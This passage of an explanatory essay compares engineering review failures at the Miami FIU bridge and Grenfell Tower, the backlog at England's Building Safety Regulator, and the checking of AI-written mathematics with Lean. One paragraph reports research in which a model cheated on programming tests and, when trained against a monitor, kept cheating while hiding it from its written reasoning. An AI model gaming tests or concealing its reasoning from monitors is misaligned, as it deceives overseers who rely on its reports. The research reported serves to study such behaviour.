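People from the university, the state, the county, the Federal Highway Administration and their consultants also reviewed the plans, and the NTSB counted 37 individual reviewers. At the June 2016 meeting, state engineers told FIGG to pay particular attention to the shear forces at the joints through every phase of construction. FIGG answered that the final design would verify the stresses at each step. The state had marked its written comments "for information only", and it did not do its own calculations or examine FIGG's, partly because category 2 bridges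 had an independent peer review for that purpose. The peer reviewer did not examine the problem that the state's engineers had correctly identified.

### The cracks

The contractor cast the main span on temporary supports beside the road. On February 24, 2018, as workers removed the supports and the span began to carry its own weight, they heard a loud crack. They found a crack where member 11 met the deck and a similar one at the other end of the span.

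Bolton, Perez reported the cracks four days later and asked whether the designer, FIGG, had expected them. Its report put some of them in the wrong place on a drawing. FIGG replied on March 7, pointing out the mistake and asking for better descriptions of the cracks. It expected the contractor to seal the cracks at member 11 under the state's standard specifications.

On March 10, contractors carried the 950-ton span to its piers on motorised platforms. The platforms had to support it some distance in from its ends, which would have put member 11 in tension during the move, so crews had earlier tightened two steel rods inside the member to compress the concrete. Once the span was on its piers, they released the rods as planned, and the cracks grew much larger.

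The north end had also moved from a continuous support in the casting yard to four stacks of thin plates on the pier, none of them directly under the truss. The force from member 11 now had to spread sideways to the plates through concrete that the pipe sleeves had weakened.

Engineers often accept cracks up to about 0.016 inch wide in reinforced concrete. The NTSB reports that the bridge's cracks were more than 40 times that width, or over 0.6 inch, and that a photograph from March 13 shows cracks 3 to 4 inches deep. Florida's specifications generally treat a crack deeper than half an inch as structural and require the engineer of record to provide a signed and sealed evaluation of it. Cracks as wide as the bridge's meant that the steel across the joint had stretched permanently or possibly broken.

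MCM emailed FIGG photographs on the afternoon of March 12, describing some of the cracks as "rather large and/or of concern". FIGG's design manager replied the next morning that the firm did not see a safety issue, and recommended adding plates between the pier and the north end of the span, directly under the truss. FIGG's engineer of record, named by ENR as W. Denney Pate, left the state a similar message that afternoon. At 5:18 p.m. the design manager wrote that FIGG had evaluated the cracks further and confirmed that they were not a safety issue. He also recommended retightening the rods in member 11.

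Structural Technologies, the specialist firm that was to do this work, told MCM on March 14 that the engineer of record needed to analyse the bridge before anyone did more to it. MCM replied that the firm had misunderstood, because FIGG had already confirmed that the cracks were not a safety concern. MCM asked the firm to come as soon as possible.

### The morning of March 15

Pate went onto the span at about 8 a.m. and looked at the cracks. At a meeting an hour later, he told representatives of the university, the state, MCM and Bolton, Perez that there was no safety concern. According to the minutes taken by Bolton, Perez, he also said that the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs. FIGG's minutes omit this remark. Bolton, Perez also wrote that FIGG had assured everyone that the span was safe, while FIGG wrote that nobody had expressed concern.

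Bolton, Perez learned at this meeting that a crew was already preparing to tighten the rods. It asked for a written plan but received only a verbal description. By its own account, it also asked for review and approval of the repairs, including peer review, before work began. Its specialist inspector for this kind of work was not on site, so the firm sent its own employees to watch.

The crew tightened the two rods in turn, in steps of 50 kips, up to 280 kips each. FIGG expected the cracks to stay the same or shrink, and had asked to be told at once if they grew. A Bolton, Perez employee watching from the deck saw no growth. The span collapsed in less than two seconds, immediately after the crew finished, so watching the cracks gave no useful warning.

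FIGG's reasoning was understandable. The cracks had grown after the crew released the rods, so tightening them again seemed to reverse the harm. But a rod pulling along a member at 32 degrees pushed the joint sideways more than it clamped it. For one rod at 280 kips, the forces were:

northward push: 280 × cos 32° ≈ 237 kips

downward clamp: 280 × sin 32° ≈ 148 kips

Even with the generous friction FIGG had assumed, the clamp would have added at most 148 kips of resistance against 237 kips of extra push. The NTSB thinks only the lower rod had much effect on the failing surface, because the upper rod was anchored in the concrete that was breaking away. Member 12 had been resisting much of the push from member 11, and its connection to the deck then burst apart.

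Pate told investigators that the work would return the bridge to its "pre-existing condition" and so did not change the design, which would mean it needed no new peer review. The NTSB disagreed because the span now rested on different supports, the cracks were much larger than they had been in the casting yard, and the top of the connection had shifted north. Tightening a rod could not repair the broken concrete. The NTSB concluded that the work was a design change that needed an independent peer review and an engineer's seal before it began.

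FIGG emailed instructions for a change to the visibly damaged bridge, and the crew carried them out two days later over a road with six lanes open. The change to the Hyatt's rods had at least appeared on shop drawings stamped by engineers.

### Why everyone deferred to FIGG

Each organisation had some reason to trust the designer, FIGG. The university had no engineers to form a second opinion, and the state was unfamiliar with this kind of bridge. FIGG was the engineering consultant to the contractor, MCM, and state rules made the engineer of record responsible for evaluating structural cracks. FIGG also knew the design best and had a specific explanation for everything it recommended.

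On most projects, this deference works well because the designer can usually tell a harmless crack from a serious one. It fails when the crack comes from an error in the design. FIGG was judging the cracks with the same mistaken idea of the connection's strength that had produced them. Its engineers said that their discussion with MCM on March 13 had been only about the beam under the end of the deck, not the connection above it. At the Hyatt, too, the owner had asked the original engineers to check their own work after part of the atrium roof fell.

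Landsberg compared the episode to the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold. He thought each organisation had assumed that the bridge was fine if the engineer of record said so, and that the engineer would be to blame if it was not. The repeated messages probably reinforced this assumption. By March 14, MCM was passing on FIGG's assurance as a settled finding, although nobody outside FIGG had checked it.

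Nobody needed to prove FIGG wrong before closing the road. If FIGG had turned out to be right, a closure would have caused only a few hours of traffic delay. MCM already had the state's permission to close two westbound lanes whenever it needed to, and FIGG had helped arrange a full closure for the move five days earlier. Bolton, Perez could have acted together with the state and the university, and the state could have ordered a closure by itself. The state had ordered closures or taken similar precautions at other damaged bridges. The NTSB found that those at the meeting never discussed closing the road or propping up the span.

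### Florida's response

In July 2019, Florida passed a law requiring its transport department to review the design plans of any project on, under or over its roads, whoever pays for it. The department also drafted rules that would let it reject designs that do not meet its standards, and would require people on such projects to report cracks that might endanger the public. The law makes clear who must review the plans, but the department had already reviewed this bridge's plans in 2016 without examining the calculations, so a review of the same kind would probably miss the same error.

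The NTSB made more specific recommendations. It asked Florida to:

- require peer reviewers of category 2 bridges to check the forces at every connection
- see proof of a reviewer's qualification before accepting its final certificate
- have its own staff monitor and inspect unusual bridges built by local bodies
- require those in charge to clear the bridge, close the road and support the span as soon as structural cracks appear

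The last of these would have saved lives in Miami even if nobody had found the design error, because it does not require anyone to diagnose the crack correctly. It would also mean closing roads for some cracks that turn out to be harmless.

The NTSB also asked AASHTO to cover redundancy in its guidance on concrete bridges and footbridges. It told FIGG to train its staff in calculating the clamping force and to obtain a reviewer's qualification letter before signing a contract. ENR reported that FIGG and Louis Berger declined to comment further when the final report came out.

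These recommendations would make a peer review more complete and the reviewer better qualified, but they would still let the designer hire the reviewer and negotiate the fee. A reviewer who must check every connection can still underbid for the work and run short of time, as Louis Berger did.

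## Fire safety rules in England before and after Grenfell Tower

A public authority reviewed the work on Grenfell Tower, a block of council flats in west London, whereas the Florida bridge's designer hired its own reviewer. However, the authority was part of the same council that owned the tower. Between 2012 and 2016, contractors covered the 1970s concrete building with insulation and aluminium panels. On June 14, 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor reached this new outer wall and engulfed almost the whole building within a few hours. The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report government response* gives the number of dead as 72, including 18 children.

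Each panel had two thin aluminium sheets bonded to a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that these panels were primarily responsible for the fire's rapid spread. Its *Phase 2 Report* (2024) traces how they came to be on the building.

### One sentence of law and a long guidance document

Requirement B4(1) of England's Building Regulations sets a performance requirement for external walls. The walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire" across their own surface and between buildings, given the building's height, use and position. The requirement does not specify a material, a test or a distance.

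Designers looked for those details in Approved Document B, the government's fire safety guidance. It has less legal force than New Zealand's acceptable solutions, which a council must accept. In an English court, following the guidance tends to count in a builder's favour and ignoring it tends to count against the builder, but a wall built to the guidance can still be unlawful.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that construction professionals routinely treated the guidance as a definitive statement of what the law required. It thought this was inevitable when officials write guidance in prescriptive terms, because many professionals are uncomfortable with broad requirements and lack the competence to choose materials that meet them.

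The guidance also assumed that each flat in a block was a compartment whose walls and floors would contain a fire while firefighters put it out, so residents of other flats could stay where they were. It accepted that flames might leave a window and enter the flat above, because so few people would then need to move. But a continuous layer of combustible material over the outside of a block lets fire spread between all the compartments. Nobody revised the guidance to warn designers of this when builders began to cover old towers in such materials, an omission the Inquiry calls a fundamental flaw.

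### How a wall could be accepted

Under Approved Document B, a designer could show that a wall complied in two ways. One, which the industry called the "linear route", was to choose materials by their fire class. Any outer surface more than 18 metres above the ground had to meet a British rating called Class 0 or a European equivalent. If the building had a storey at 18 metres or higher, all insulation in the external wall had to meet a stricter standard, "limited combustibility". Barriers that could resist fire for 30 minutes had to close off the cavity behind the panels at each floor and around windows. A plan checker could verify these requirements from drawings and product certificates.

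The other option was a large-scale test under British Standard BS 8414. A laboratory builds a section of the complete wall, about 8 metres high, and lights a large timber fire in an opening at its base to imitate flames coming out of a flat. The wall fails if the temperature 5 metres above the opening rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes. A designer could use combustible insulation if the whole wall passed. The result applied only to that combination of parts, which many in the industry did not understand. Nobody seems to have asked whether a wall could pass and still spread fire too far for residents to stay in their flats.

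In June 2014 the Building Control Alliance, which represented councils' building control departments and their private competitors, suggested a cheaper option, in which an accredited laboratory could use test data it already had to write an opinion on whether an untested wall would pass. The Inquiry knew of no earlier formal suggestion that such a study, called a desktop assessment, could show compliance.

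If a laboratory has tested panel A with insulation X and panel B with insulation Y, neither test shows how panel A would perform with insulation Y, because the parts affect each other. A panel may melt and expose the insulation, and the alliance had warned in its own note that flames in a cavity can stretch to ten times their usual length. An expert might still make a good estimate. But a council officer who could not judge the wall was unlikely to be able to judge the expert's opinion either, and relied on the laboratory's reputation, much as New Zealand's councils had relied on product appraisals.

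### How the refurbishment passed

Nobody commissioned a large-scale test or a desktop assessment of Grenfell's wall. Most witnesses who testified about its design either thought the team had used the linear route or did not know which route it had used.

The tower's managers had hired Exova, a firm of fire engineers, to write a fire safety strategy for the refurbished building. In its last draft, from November 2013, Exova stated that the changes would not worsen external fire spread and promised to confirm this with an analysis in a later version. The team had not yet chosen the panels. Exova never wrote the later version, and none of the other firms made sure that it did.

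The wall clearly failed one check on the linear route, because its insulation was not of limited combustibility. The insulation was plastic foam made by Celotex and, in a few places, Kingspan. The alliance's 2014 note had warned officers that rigid foam boards did not meet this standard. An officer who knew what the insulation was could have rejected the design.

The panels were harder to reject under the guidance. Their certificate suggested that they met Class 0, which describes only how a surface behaves, and an aluminium surface behaves well even with polyethylene behind it. The guidance also limited the combustibility of "filler material", but the Inquiry rejected the argument that this included a panel's core, because "filler" normally means something that fills gaps and nobody in the industry seems to have used the word for a core before the fire. An officer would therefore have had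 to judge under B4(1) whether the wall adequately resisted fire. Another rule made this easier to judge, because work on an existing building must not make it comply less well than before, and the old wall was bare concrete.

The council's building control department did not ask that question. The surveyor, John Hoban, told the Inquiry that he had been handling up to 130 projects at a time. The law then gave a council five weeks to decide on full plans, or two months by agreement, and required it to pass them unless they were defective or showed a breach of the building regulations. The council also had to consult the fire authority, but both usually expected the consultation to cover only escape routes and firefighters' access. The council issued its completion certificate in July 2016.

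The manufacturers had made the officer's job harder. Celotex passed a large-scale test in 2014 after adding fire-resisting boards to the test wall, then left the boards out of its description of the wall. Kingspan used a 2005 test of one wall to sell its insulation for tall buildings of other designs. Arconic, which made the panels, had known since the mid-2000s that they burned much worse when folded into boxes called cassettes, as they were at Grenfell, than when riveted flat. It did not tell the body that certified them. The Inquiry found that all three companies had misled the market, though Arconic denied doing so.

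This deception only partly explains the approval. Celotex stated in its literature that its test result applied only to the wall it had tested, which had cement-based panels rather than aluminium ones, so a careful reader could have seen that Grenfell's wall was different. Arconic's conduct was harder to detect because no officer could have found its unpublished test results. A prescriptive rule about material classes depends on honest testing as much as a performance calculation does.

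A large-scale fire test would have stopped the Grenfell Tower cladding design. In the summer of 2017, the government had laboratories test walls with polyethylene-cored panels, and the walls failed even when they were insulated with mineral wool, which does not burn, instead of foam.

### Ten predictions of a fire in Glasgow

If Exova had completed its analysis, the council would have had to judge a prediction about fire. An experiment in Glasgow in July 2006 shows how inaccurate such predictions can be. Rein, Torero and colleagues furnished a flat in a 23-storey tower with a sofa, desks and full bookcases. They lit a wastepaper basket beside the sofa and recorded the fire with more than 270 temperature sensors in the living room (*Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test*, 2009).

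Seven teams of specialists tried to predict the fire without seeing any measurements from it. They knew the size and material of every piece of furniture, had 50 photographs of the flat, and knew when someone would break a window from outside. They also had measurements from a laboratory fire in a copy of the sofa, which the organisers extinguished after a third of the sofa had burned. Rein and colleagues note that this is far more information than a modeller normally has.

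The living room reached flashover, when almost everything exposed in a room catches fire at nearly the same time, five minutes after ignition. The teams submitted ten simulations. CFAST treats each room as a hot upper layer above a cooler lower one, while FDS divides the space into thousands of small cells.

| Simulation | Program | Time to flashover (seconds) | Highest average smoke temperature (°C) |
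|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | CFAST | 850 | 790 |
| A2 | FDS | 290 | 500 |
| B | FDS | 840 | 690 |
| C | CFAST | none | 200 |
| D1 | FDS | 200 | 720 |
| D2 | FDS | 80 | 1,150 |
| E1 | FDS | 180 | 900 |
| E2 | FDS | 180 | 610 |
| F1 | FDS | 720 | 590 |
| F2 | FDS | 850 | 720 |
| Actual fire | | 300 | 750 |

Rein and colleagues conclude that no simulation accurately predicted the time to flashover. One simulation in their results was only 10 seconds off, but it underestimated the highest temperature by 250°C, so the match on time may have been luck.

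Most of the difference between the predictions came from the users' inputs, especially their assumptions about how quickly one burning object would ignite the next. These assumptions control the heat release rate, the amount of heat the fire gives off each second, which determines most of what follows. Chance differences between fires do not explain the gap, because when the researchers burned a second, identical flat with much more ventilation, its time to flashover was within 10 seconds of the first flat's. The choice of program does not explain it either, since the eight FDS simulations alone ranged from 80 to 850 seconds.

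A designer who submits a fire calculation normally compares the time people have to escape with the time they need. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone needs 240 seconds to get out and that flashover marks the end of the time available, although smoke would make a real room deadly earlier:

simulation F2: 850 ÷ 240 ≈ 3.5

actual fire: 300 ÷ 240 ≈ 1.25

simulation D2: 80 ÷ 240 ≈ 0.33

A reviewer who received only the first calculation would see a very large safety margin. Checking the arithmetic or rerunning the same file would only confirm that margin. To test it, the reviewer would have to ask where the heat release rate came from, or have someone build a separate model without seeing the first.

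Fire modellers can reasonably reply that the Dalmarnock teams were asked for the most accurate forecast possible, not a safe design. Rein and colleagues, who set the task and are modellers themselves, stress this point. An engineer designing a building usually chooses a severe fire and adds safety factors, and does not try to predict which bookcase will catch fire first. Once the heat release rate is known, the programs predict conditions away from the flames well. New Zealand and Sweden have gone further and recommend the fire growth and maximum heat release that designers should use for each type of building, which removes much of the freedom of choice that made the Dalmarnock predictions vary.

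The programs also did better once the test results were known. In *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One*, Rein, Jahn and Torero (2011) adjusted uncertain inputs and came within 10 to 50 percent of the average smoke temperatures, though local temperatures were still out by 20 to 200 percent. This is weak evidence that the programs can predict a fire in a new design, because a designer has no measurements to adjust the model to. In a separate exercise with a bedroom fire, predictions varied significantly even when the modellers had the measured heat release rate.

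The reply therefore holds for calculations that start from a fire someone else has specified, but it offers little support when a designer must predict how a fire will grow through an unfamiliar wall. The study covers only one room and the 2006 versions of two programs, so it cannot give an error rate for today's models. It also did not test desktop assessments, which were based on judgement and old test results.

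### The Hackitt review and the ban on combustible walls

After the fire, the government asked Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired the Health and Safety Executive, to review the building regulations. In December 2017 she called for strict limits on desktop assessments. In her final report, in May 2018, she described an industry in which people misunderstood the rules or ignored them to save money and time. She proposed a new regulator that could stop construction of tall residential buildings at set points. She wanted to keep performance requirements because she thought detailed rules let designers avoid responsibility for the result and could not keep up with complex buildings.

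The government adopted the idea of a regulator but set prescriptive rules for external walls. Since December 2018, the external walls of new residential buildings with a storey at 18 metres or higher may contain only materials in the top two European fire classes, apart from listed items such as seals and membranes. The rule also covers hospitals, care homes and later work on the walls of such buildings. In 2022 the government banned panels with a polyethylene core, like those used on Grenfell Tower, on new buildings of any height.

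For these buildings, a designer can no longer justify a combustible wall with a large-scale test or a desktop assessment. The ban excludes some walls that might be safe, such as certain timber designs, and its 18-metre threshold is abrupt, since fire does not behave very differently at 17 metres. But a checker can apply the ban by reading a certificate, and Grenfell's wall would have failed on two counts. Given how few of the people involved could assess a wall's performance, the ban was probably worth these drawbacks. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommends a middle course for the guidance. It wants officials to draft the guidance conservatively, so that people who follow it can be highly confident of meeting the requirement, and to review it at least once a year.

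### Approval before construction starts

The Building Safety Act 2022 created the Building Safety Regulator, which took over building control for "higher-risk" buildings in October 2023. These are mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Their developers could previously choose a private inspector, as New Zealand's developers once chose certifiers, but can no longer do so.

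The regulator examines a project at three gateways. The first is part of planning permission and the third comes before people move in. *‘Assure yourself, and you will have a much easier time assuring us’*, Apps's interview with the regulator's deputy director, Tim Galloway, describes the second as a "hold point", because work cannot begin until the regulator is satisfied that the design meets the functional requirements. Under the old system, builders could start before the council had decided, and the council had to find a fault to refuse. At gateway 2, the applicant has to demonstrate compliance. An unfinished fire strategy like Exova's would now be a reason to stop the project.

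The regulator should decide on a new building within 12 weeks and on work to an existing one within 8, but it has never come close to meeting these deadlines consistently. The figures below come from Housing Today (2026), two quarterly reports by the Building Safety Regulator (2026) and Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications*.

| New buildings at gateway 2 | Share of decisions that were approvals | Median time to approve |
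|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 39% | 43 weeks |
| January to March 2026 | 61% | 22 weeks |
| April to June 2026 | 89% | 22 weeks |
| May to July 2026 | 91% | 22 weeks |

The 2026 times leave out complex cases, which took a median of 32 to 36 weeks. Times improved after the regulator created an "innovation unit" in August 2025, which brought building inspectors, fire specialists and structural engineers into one team. Before that, the regulator had assembled a separate team for each case. The regulator also sends batches of applications to engineering firms. According to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data May 2026* (2026), these cases take 12 to 14 weeks to decide, counted from the day the firm receives them.

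The Building Safety Regulator's latest *Building control approval application data* reports a median wait of 20 weeks for ordinary cases in London around October 2026, when a levy on new housing took effect. After a surge of applications connected with the levy, 183 new buildings were waiting for a decision, up from 138 in June.

### What the approval rate leaves out

The approval rate counts only applications that reach a decision. Many never do, because the regulator finds them incomplete or the applicant withdraws them. FIS (2026), a trade body for interior contractors, gives the numbers for May 11 to August 1, 2026:

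| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time to approve | Invalid or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings | 45 | 91% | 22 weeks | 15 |
| Work inside existing buildings | 166 | 77% | 32 weeks | 257 |
| Replacing unsafe external walls | 110 | 85% | 34 weeks | 19 |
| Health service buildings | 19 | 84% | 24 weeks | 9 |
| All | 340 | 82% | – | 300 |

Including the 300 applications that were invalid or withdrawn, the share that ended in approval was:

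(0.82 × 340) ÷ (340 + 300) ≈ 44 percent

Apps's interview, which predates the innovation unit, gives a figure of 31 percent, apparently on the same basis. The improvement is real but smaller than the rise from 39 to 91 percent suggests. Work inside existing buildings accounts for most of the failures, and only about 30 percent of applications for such work were approved.

This work also fills most of the queue. On June 28, 2026, the regulator had 1,505 gateway 2 applications in progress, of which 952 were for internal work. Inside Housing's *BSR is ‘preventing unsafe homes from being built’, deputy director says* reports Galloway's admission that the regulator had underestimated its workload, mostly because it received more applications than expected for minor work. The regulator's quarterly report (2026) estimates the size of the queue by multiplying weekly arrivals by the time each case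 takes:

at the current 28 weeks: 43 × 28 ≈ 1,200 applications

at the 8-week target: 43 × 8 ≈ 340 applications

The actual number is below 1,200, probably because invalid applications leave the queue early, but still nearly three times the number the target implies. Hiring has helped only to a limited extent. In late June, 335 people were working on applications, about two-thirds of whom worked for outside organisations.

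### Developers' complaints and poor applications

Developers complain that delays add cost and stop homes being built. The regulator replies that many applications do not show that the building would be safe. Galloway told Apps that some applicants had not shown that the foundations could support the building or how the walls would be tied together. Galloway also described one applicant whose own analysis showed that the smoke control system would push smoke into escape routes, and others who wanted to replace dangerous cladding but could not show that the new cladding was less combustible.

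These are serious faults, and a council with five weeks and an overworked surveyor might have missed them. But Galloway chose the examples, so they do not show how common such faults are. When he spoke, the regulator was turning away 44 percent of applications because information was missing, but missing information does not show that a design is dangerous.

The regulator was responsible for some of the missing information. *Thousands of new homes left unoccupied due to building safety approval backlog* (Tuahene, 2026) reports that a parliamentary committee called for better processes in late 2025, after developers complained of delays and too little guidance on how to demonstrate safety. On June 22, 2026, more than two and a half years after the gateways opened, the regulator published guidance on the level of detail it expected and on common shortfalls.

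The regulator also missed its forecasts. Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* describes an October 2025 plan to clear 91 old applications for new buildings, covering about 21,000 homes. The regulator expected to decide 77 of them by the end of November but had decided 29 by November 24. It blamed the complexity of the cases and the time spent dealing with applicants.

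Some of the complaint about lost housing is overstated. According to the regulator's newest figures, 24,689 approved homes were under construction and builders had not yet started another 24,833. A gap between approval and construction is normal, but this one suggests that finance, demand or construction costs also hold projects back. San Francisco's first core-only towers also waited a year or more for approval, even though the city was reviewing a handful of unusual designs rather than every tall block of flats in a country.

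The delay at gateway 3 is harder to defend, because the homes are already built. Tuahene reports that 55 of 158 applications in 2025 took more than three months, against a target of eight weeks, and that 5,594 finished homes stood empty. Most of these projects presumably began under the old rules, since by June 2026 no new building approved at gateway 2 had reached gateway 3. When buildings approved at gateway 2 do reach gateway 3, the regulator will already have a full set of approved drawings to compare them with, which should make the check quicker.

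Insurers have a similar complaint. Simmons (2026) argues in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims* that uncertainty about approvals prolongs repairs to damaged buildings and raises the cost of housing their residents elsewhere.

Delayed decisions on replacement cladding do the most harm because they leave residents at risk, whereas delays on new towers cost money. In November 2025, applications to replace cladding took 44 weeks, and 32 percent of decisions were approvals. By the summer of 2026, the approval rate had reached 85 percent and newer applications were taking about 22 weeks. But *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026) reported a 33-week wait in October, with 4,697 blocks being monitored for possible work, 12 percent more than in January.

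For many of these blocks, the 2018 ban already determines which materials the new wall may contain, so the regulator mainly needs to check how the wall attaches to the building, how it closes off cavities and how residents will stay safe during the work. The regulator could reasonably prioritise these applications over minor internal work. The government has proposed another Building Safety Bill, which would put more pressure on owners to repair unsafe blocks and help them recover the cost from others. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect some of the biggest practical causes of delay to remain.

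## AI work that its reviewers cannot fully judge

England's Building Safety Regulator receives more applications than it can decide on time. People who review work by artificial intelligence (AI) also receive more than they can read, and they often have no reliable way to tell whether it is right. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. Some mathematicians could not follow even the papers on problems they knew well.

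### Rules for the method or a test of the result

An organisation that relies on AI can set rules for how the system works, judge what it produces, or only screen the output for gross failures. Such rules resemble prescriptive requirements. A software company might require an AI system to run a fixed set of tests before every change, or to write out each step of its reasoning. Judging the output is closer to reviewing a performance-based design, and screening for gross failures resembles a plan check.

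Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the nonprofit lab Ought, argued for supervising an AI system's method in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). Developers often train AI systems by rewarding good results, which works when somebody can measure the results soon enough, but nobody can do that for a ten-year forecast. A system that learns from what its supervisors can see may also learn to produce work that only looks good to them. If people understand and check each step, they can have some confidence in an answer before anyone can test it. As with a prescriptive code, the drawback is that a system confined to steps people understand can't use a better method that they don't understand.

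Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of this argument in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They had GPT-4o monitor a newer, stronger model for cheating on programming tasks, such as making a test pass without solving the problem. GPT-4o caught about 95 percent of one set of cheats when it could read the stronger model's written reasoning, and about 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers trained the stronger model heavily to avoid reasoning that the monitor flagged, it kept cheating and stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

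### Machine-checked proofs

In February 2026, after its model had attempted ten research-level math problems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. A machine-checked proof, which is written in a formal language so that a small program can verify every step, removes much of this difficulty.

OpenAI uses Lean, a language in which a file contains definitions, a theorem and a proof. Lean rejects the proof unless every step follows, under fixed rules, from the definitions, a few basic axioms or results that Lean has already verified. The kernel, the part of Lean that does the checking, applies the same rules however long the proof is and whether a person or a machine wrote it. No building review is nearly as conclusive, because even a complete check of the calculations would depend on how well the computer model represents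 the building.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an article by the Italian technology company noze about an earlier OpenAI release, explains that Lean's kernel does not check everything. Someone can add an axiom that assumes what the proof should show, or take a shortcut around a missing step. Both are fairly easy to search for. It is harder to check that the formal theorem matches what the mathematician meant.

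Suppose, for illustration, that somebody wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. By mistake, the formal statement says "odd numbers" instead of "primes". Lean would accept a very short proof, because any even number n is the sum of two odd numbers:

n = 1 + (n − 1)

A proof could be correct at every step and still leave Goldbach's conjecture open because it proved a different statement. An engineer who calculates a safety margin from the wrong demand makes the same kind of mistake.

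Subtle mistakes are common in formalised theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that a team translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. The team then had two AI models search the translations in three rounds, which exposed mistakes that the human reviewers had missed in 11 of the 50. In another 7 cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team fixed the mistakes before release, and nobody has found another since. FormalConjectures, a larger public collection, had 3,604 statements by October 2, 2026, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections of this kind.

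People still have far less to check than before, because a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof. But they also have to read the definitions the theorem depends on, which may require a specialist if the field is unfamiliar.

### When the paper and the code differ

Even a correct formal theorem does not show that the accompanying paper is correct. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize. The problem is whether the equations for a flowing fluid always have smooth solutions. In OpenAI's solution, a fluid that starts out smooth breaks down within a finite time. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI's agents reached the result in about 88 hours and spent another 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean.

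Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they do not contain the same proof. They explain the problem with a small example. A user asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user's proof relied on this factorisation:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

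The factorisation in the user's proof is wrong, because at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but a user who saw only that Lean had accepted the file would not learn that their own proof was wrong.

The differences in the Navier–Stokes work are more technical. One estimate in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution using four more derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem uses five, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. The paper and the code also have different bounds and arguments for an estimate of the fluid's pressure.

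Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore fairly well supported. But readers who study the paper to learn the method are at a disadvantage, because Lean has not verified the argument in it.

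Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The proof concerns the worst case, so we cannot infer from it how often the translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong or how hard the error would be to spot. When the researchers asked ChatGPT about the first estimate, it took three minutes and 24 seconds to point out the difference between four derivatives and five.

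### How the 722 manuscripts have fared

The October manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

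About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). If each family has one main result, more than 200 main results have no Lean version.

A Lean file in the repository does not always cover the paper's main claim. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an outside reading of part of the release, lists 38 entries and labels 19 as having a formal version of the main claim. These labels come from a first pass, and nobody had compiled all the files to confirm them. In four of the nine manuscripts in one family, the formal files covered only supporting lemmas. Another paper relied on an outside result from August 2026 that no journal had refereed. A reader who sees Lean files beside such a paper could assume that more was checked than actually was, as could someone who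 saw the three stamps on the Hyatt Regency's shop drawings.

When OpenAI released the manuscripts, it warned that some results without a formal version could have problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 more papers, correcting proofs, hypotheses and claims. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae, however, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, and adds that faults in some of the corrected papers had invalidated their conclusions.

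Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 percent, but this counts only the fatal errors that somebody has found. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool that checks proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions of all eleven still held after revision. If the other papers are similar, most of the results may well be right even though many of the written proofs contain mistakes. However, eleven papers on famous problems are not a random sample, and the details come from the tool's own website.

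Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects something similar, according to Infobae. He thinks most of the papers will turn out to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about proofs without a Lean version.

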